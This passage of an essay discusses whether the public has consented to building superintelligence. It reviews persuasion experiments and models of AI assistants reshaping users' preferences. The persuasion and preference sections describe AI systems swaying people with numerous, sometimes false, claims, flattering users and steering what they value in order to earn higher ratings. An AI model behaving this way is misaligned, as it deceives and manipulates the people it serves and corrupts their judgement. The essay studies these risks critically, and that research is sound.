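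OpenAI's Sam Altman once talked of letting much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, because if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* contrasts this with what followed, and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots or solicited their opinions about them. That is slightly unfair, since in 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI funded experiments in collecting public input. But those exercises were about how AI should behave, and the companies would have kept building it whatever the participants thought.

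Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which makes it sound as though nobody decides. Others in the industry have thought that humanity needed them in particular. By Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, but sincerity didn't give it a public mandate, and the founders themselves didn't accept one another's good intentions as enough.

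By September 2026, leaders of major AI companies were calling for a slower pace so that government regulation could catch up. In doing so, they conceded that someone outside the companies should have authority over the work. But they were mainly asking for guardrails, and a company can sincerely want regulation and still intend to finish the system whatever the public thinks of it.

### What elected officials have decided

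American officials have made some decisions about AI, mostly in favour of building it quickly. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a plan that Trump had embraced by March 2026. The plan addressed child safety and electricity prices to some extent, encouraged companies to build data centres quickly, and aimed to override any state regulation of AI. Voters in all fifty states would then lose the chance to refuse through their state governments. In late September, Trump and a group of technology executives agreed on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations of AI models, without any new binding federal rules. At the end of October, Mousicos reported that Congress had still passed no federal law regulating AI.

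This makes Lazar and Pascal's original complaint harder to sustain. The companies are no longer deciding entirely by themselves, because an elected president supports what they are doing. His support confers more legitimacy than a board of directors could, but not a great deal, since AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election and most Americans now seem to want a slower pace than he does. Representative governments often do unpopular things legitimately, but voters can usually punish them and reverse the policy later, which is a weaker remedy if the policy leads to something irreversible.

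The midterm elections of November 2026 came a little closer to the kind Häggström asked for, because AI was a campaign issue. But much of the argument was about data centres, whose noise bothers people living nearby. Fortune also reports that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. A voter who wanted to reject superintelligence might well have struggled to find a candidate who offered that choice.

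### Panels, company consultations and public developers

A *mini-public* is a group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question and then give a considered judgement. The hundred-person panel in the test for supporters of rapid development would be a mini-public. Mini-publics improve on polls mainly because their members have time to learn and to hear objections. Their members are also less likely than legislators to weigh the wishes of campaign donors.

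A hundred people is a small sample for a decision this important. If 55% of the public would oppose building superintelligence after months of study, a random panel of 100 would still have about a 13% chance of producing a majority in favour. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below 0.1%. Even with a larger panel, whoever chooses the expert witnesses can influence the result. The members also can't consent on anyone else's behalf, so a legislature or other body with authority would still have to act on their recommendation.

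Panels are probably better suited to some questions than others. Ordinary people can judge which changes to their working lives they would welcome and how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, but not whether a particular model is hiding its abilities. A panel drawn from the whole world would include people like the Kenyan farmer, who can't vote in an American election, but there is no world parliament to carry out its verdict.

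AI companies could also run such panels themselves. Lazar and Pascal welcome these efforts and think they have already led to some improvements, but they argue that democratic input falls short of democratic control because the company still sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. When the public's interest conflicts with returns on investment, for instance over what data to train on, they expect companies to favor the investors, who have put in tens of billions of dollars.

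The proposed Democracy Levels framework tries to measure this difference by ranking organisations on how much decision-making power they have handed to a democratic process. At the bottom, the organisation decides alone. Higher up, it consults the public, and higher still, the public's decisions bind it. The companies' experiments of 2023 would rank fairly low. Such a scale could stop a company from presenting a consultation as a mandate, but the ranking has to be considered alongside what the public is allowed to decide. A company could give citizens binding power over its chatbot's politeness and keep for itself the decision to build a superintelligence.

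Lazar and Pascal would add a "public option", a publicly funded AI developer that works alongside private companies but purely in the public interest. It would need far more money than existing American programmes provide. It would have no investors to satisfy, but a government might have other reasons to want superintelligence, such as getting it before China does. A public developer would therefore need a democratic greenlight as much as OpenAI does, and before it has spent so much that stopping is politically impossible.

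## AI systems that change the people whose consent is sought

Suppose a country holds a referendum in 2036 on whether a public developer may build superintelligence, and 70% vote yes. By then most voters have spent ten years asking AI assistants what to read, how to word a difficult email and what to make of the news. We could not tell from the result whether they voted yes because AI had served them well or because it had changed what they count as being served well.

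If AI has shaped voters' judgement of AI, their approval of it is circular. Ruth's gladness after her operation is weak evidence for the same reason, but her surgeon can ask her beforehand. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so it is too late to ask a whole public before AI has influenced anyone.

The circularity weakens the vote more as evidence than as permission. Something has always shaped voters' values, and elections still give governments the right to act. But how AI influences people matters as well as how much, because deception can invalidate permission. Miguel's doctor invalidated his consent by hiding a risk, and a company whose assistants hid the dangers of AI from voters would invalidate their permission in much the same way.

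### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a stranger, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the stranger was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

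| Persuader | Average shift towards the stance, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, and they still lost to the AI by about four points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words a message and made it wait a minute and a half before replying.

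The AI therefore seems to have won by making more claims. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. People persuaded this way may be wrong while feeling well informed.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers and AI tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

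Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

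In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. For one of the models, GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the most persuasive combination of methods could move opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at first. This combination also made the AI less accurate.

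Voters are harder to move on candidates they know well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. About a third of the effect lasted a month. In Canada, chats favouring Mark Carney raised the proportion who said they would vote for him by about five percentage points, and chats favouring Pierre Poilievre raised his by about seven. Among Massachusetts voters, the shifts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs reached double digits. A referendum on superintelligence would probably be more like that ballot measure than like a choice between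 Trump and Harris, because few people have firm views on superintelligence.

If each voter had only one such conversation, holding the vote six months later would remove most of its influence. But people may talk to their assistants every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations add up. Suppose that one conversation a month moves a voter 13 points and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. Her opinion just after each conversation would settle at

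13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points

from where she began, and would fall back to about 9 before the next one. The real build-up could be larger, because a small part of the effect seems to last much longer than a month. It could also be smaller, because someone who has heard the arguments may not be moved by them again.

The experiments also leave out much that matters in real politics, such as friends talking face to face. Their persuaders were strangers typing to paid volunteers. A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with real British petitions, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Above all, the experiments don't show that AI changes people's values. They measured opinions, voting intentions and small gifts, and a person can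 change her mind about a tax without coming to care about anything new.

In a vote about AI, a company whose AI was used to persuade voters would also have a stake in the result. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political contest could use the best AI, the company that built it could decide which positions it argues for.

### Habits and dependence

People can also come to approve of AI without being persuaded, because it has become hard to give up. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical hospitals where AI helps to read every scan. Junior radiologists learn to spot what the AI detects, while senior ones get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The paper compares them to pilots, who can lose flying skills by relying heavily on autopilot.

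Suppose that radiologists missed 10% of tumours before they started using an AI. They now miss 11%, because they and the AI overlook the same ones. Without the AI they would miss 15%, because they are out of practice. Patients who are asked whether to keep the AI should say yes, and nothing is wrong with their reasoning or values. But their approval shows only that removing the AI now would be worse than keeping it. Introducing it was still a mistake, and patients could discover this only if somebody had recorded the original 10% miss rate.

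A hospital could have some radiologists read scans without AI every week, so that it has a baseline for judging the AI and can still stop using it without much difficulty. A voter who has her AI assistant summarise the arguments about AI before each election may need a similar habit, since she is relying on the product she is supposed to be judging.

### Why a system can gain by changing preferences

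An AI system may change people's preferences even if nobody wants it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using a model in which the way a person scores outcomes can change. In the model, *θ* stands for everything that affects her scoring, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action the AI takes is scored under her current *θ* and may also affect her next *θ*.

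Suppose Ruth never had the implant but uses an AI assistant to plan her evenings. Its developers have trained it to earn the highest total rating from her over two evenings. She rates an evening with the choir at 6 and an evening with medieval land records at 4. But if the assistant steers her towards the records on the first evening, she gets hooked, and from then on she rates the records at 9 and the choir at 1. Two evenings with the choir earn 6 + 6 = 12 and two with the records earn 4 + 9 = 13, so the assistant earns a higher total by changing her preferences.

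| Values used to rate the evenings | Choir twice | Land records twice |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has on each evening | 12 | 13 |
| Her earlier values throughout | 12 | 8 |
| Her changed values throughout | 2 | 18 |

The assistant loses two points by steering on the first evening and gains three on every later one, so its incentive to steer grows the further ahead it plans. In Carroll and colleagues' own example, an AI can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, so the AI loses 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives the AI 100 points for each further exposure. The AI has a net gain from the third step onward.

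Planning only one evening ahead would stop Ruth's assistant from steering her, since 6 is more than 4. But planning over a short period has its own problems. For example, a system optimised only for today's clicks will favour misleading headlines, which get clicks now but later lose the website its readers' trust.

Carroll and colleagues think chatbots' notorious flattery fits this pattern, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers. That is plausible, though flattery can raise a rating without changing what anyone wants. Something similar could happen to the public as a whole. If developers keep whichever version of an assistant its users like best, they may select versions that make people like AI, even if no one at the company intends this.

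### Slow change in social norms

An assistant can also distort people's judgement by holding their values in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values. It updates this estimate towards her actual values at a rate *λ*, while her values drift towards the estimate at a rate *α*. Friends, chance and experience also change her values, but the effect is easier to see without them.

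Suppose a user's view on some question has moved from 0 to 10, while her assistant still places her at 0. Let *α* be 0.2 and *λ* be 0.1. After one round, she has slipped back to 8 and the estimate has risen to 1. They keep approaching each other until they meet at

(0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 3.3

She has lost two-thirds of her change of mind. If the two rates were swapped, so that the assistant learned faster and influenced her less, they would meet at about 6.7. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants that adapt to their users are less likely to lock a society into outdated values. They also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user can keep relying on it while both lose touch with a changing society.

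This simulation assumes the pull towards the past, so it isn't evidence that real assistants hold people back. It also scores values by how well they suit the surrounding society. A population that fitted perfectly into an unjust society would score highly, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resistance is sometimes morally necessary.

The speed at which models change makes consultation even harder. Trivedi and colleagues observe that developers can change a model within days, while laws and customs take months or years to adapt. The public may therefore be using a different assistant by the time it has formed an opinion of the first.

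### Rules for acceptable influence

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences an AI should satisfy. Each rule either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much.

| Whose values count | What Ruth's assistant would choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Land records | Rewards changing her if the change pays |
| Those she ends up with | Land records | Ignores her earlier objections |
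| Those she starts with | Choir | Can hold her to values she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Choir | Gives up on improvements the AI could bring |
| Those she has at each moment, if the AI leaves their development alone | Choir | May stop the AI from doing much at all |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Choir | Allows influence that pays at once |
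| One set that someone has judged correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| All those she could come to have | Choir | Often allows nothing |

Following a person's initial values can turn out badly for him, even though it may look like the safest choice. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

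The last and most cautious rule in the table lets the AI act only if the result would be at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every set of values the person could come to have. Land records fail this test because, by Ruth's earlier values, they score 8 and the choir scores 12. Lessons that made her a better interpreter might pass if she would be glad of them both before and after.

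But this rule has the odd effect of giving a say to people who will never exist, as long as the AI could bring them into being. If an AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible Bob can veto anything the real Bob would welcome. This is like the town in which every resident had a veto, except that the vetoes belong to possible versions of one man.

A more practical version would count only the actual earlier and later selves. A government could ask people whether they want a new kind of assistant before its release, ask them again a year later, and treat it as accepted only if most say yes both times. This rule would reject an assistant whose only supporters were people it had changed. As with Ruth's ten yearly upgrades, each new survey would have to ask about the total change since the first. The rule would also block some changes for the better, as Yudkowsky's Last Judge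 might.

Asking people twice also does not reveal how their first consent was obtained. The condition that influence must still work once people know about it is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their views anyway. A better test is whether people keep their new views after false claims are corrected. Researchers could check every claim in a conversation, send the participant the corrections and ask for her opinion again. If she abandons her new view, the AI had misled her.

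### Schools, newspapers and markets

Many things older than AI also shape the people who judge them. Adults who approve of compulsory schooling went to school, and newspaper readers got some of their opinions about the press from newspapers. People who grew up buying and selling tend to find markets natural. Carroll and colleagues add the examples of advertising, therapy and political campaigns. If influence alone made approval worthless, all public approval would be worthless, and so would all public objections, because objectors have been influenced too.

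So the complaint has to be about particular kinds of influence. Two rival newspapers in a town will each tell readers what is wrong with the other, but an assistant talks to each user in private, where no rival can hear its claims and reply. Still, a country with one state broadcaster and a fixed school curriculum may be worse off than one with six competing chatbots. AI differs from older influences in degree, depending on how many independent suppliers there are and how easily people can do without them.

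So far, using AI doesn't seem to have made people much more approving of it. In autumn 2026, after several years of chatbots, most Americans still told pollsters they wanted slower development. That could change if assistants began to argue for their makers.

### AI as an aid to deliberation

AI might also help the public to judge AI better. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that talking to AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But they also cite newer work by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. In their own experiments, some models were more accurate than the human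 persuaders and others were much less accurate. AI can evidently inform or mislead people, and much depends on who instructs it.

This evidence comes from one-on-one conversations between a person and a chatbot. Members of a mini-public also talk to one another, and may correct the AI's errors or spread them. Organisers could reduce the danger by having different companies' models argue opposite sides, publishing their arguments and letting independent checkers correct them.

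They could also run a second panel with the same human witnesses but no AI, and compare the verdicts. With 100 members in each panel, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points, so they would need about 1,000 in each to detect a gap of five points. They should question both panels again some months later, because much of the effect of a persuasive conversation will probably have faded by then.

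Even the members of the unaided panel would have used AI in their ordinary lives, so the comparison would show the influence of the AI in the meeting room but not the influence of AI use over the previous ten years. To measure that earlier influence, researchers would need a record of what people valued earlier, and they would have to start collecting it now.
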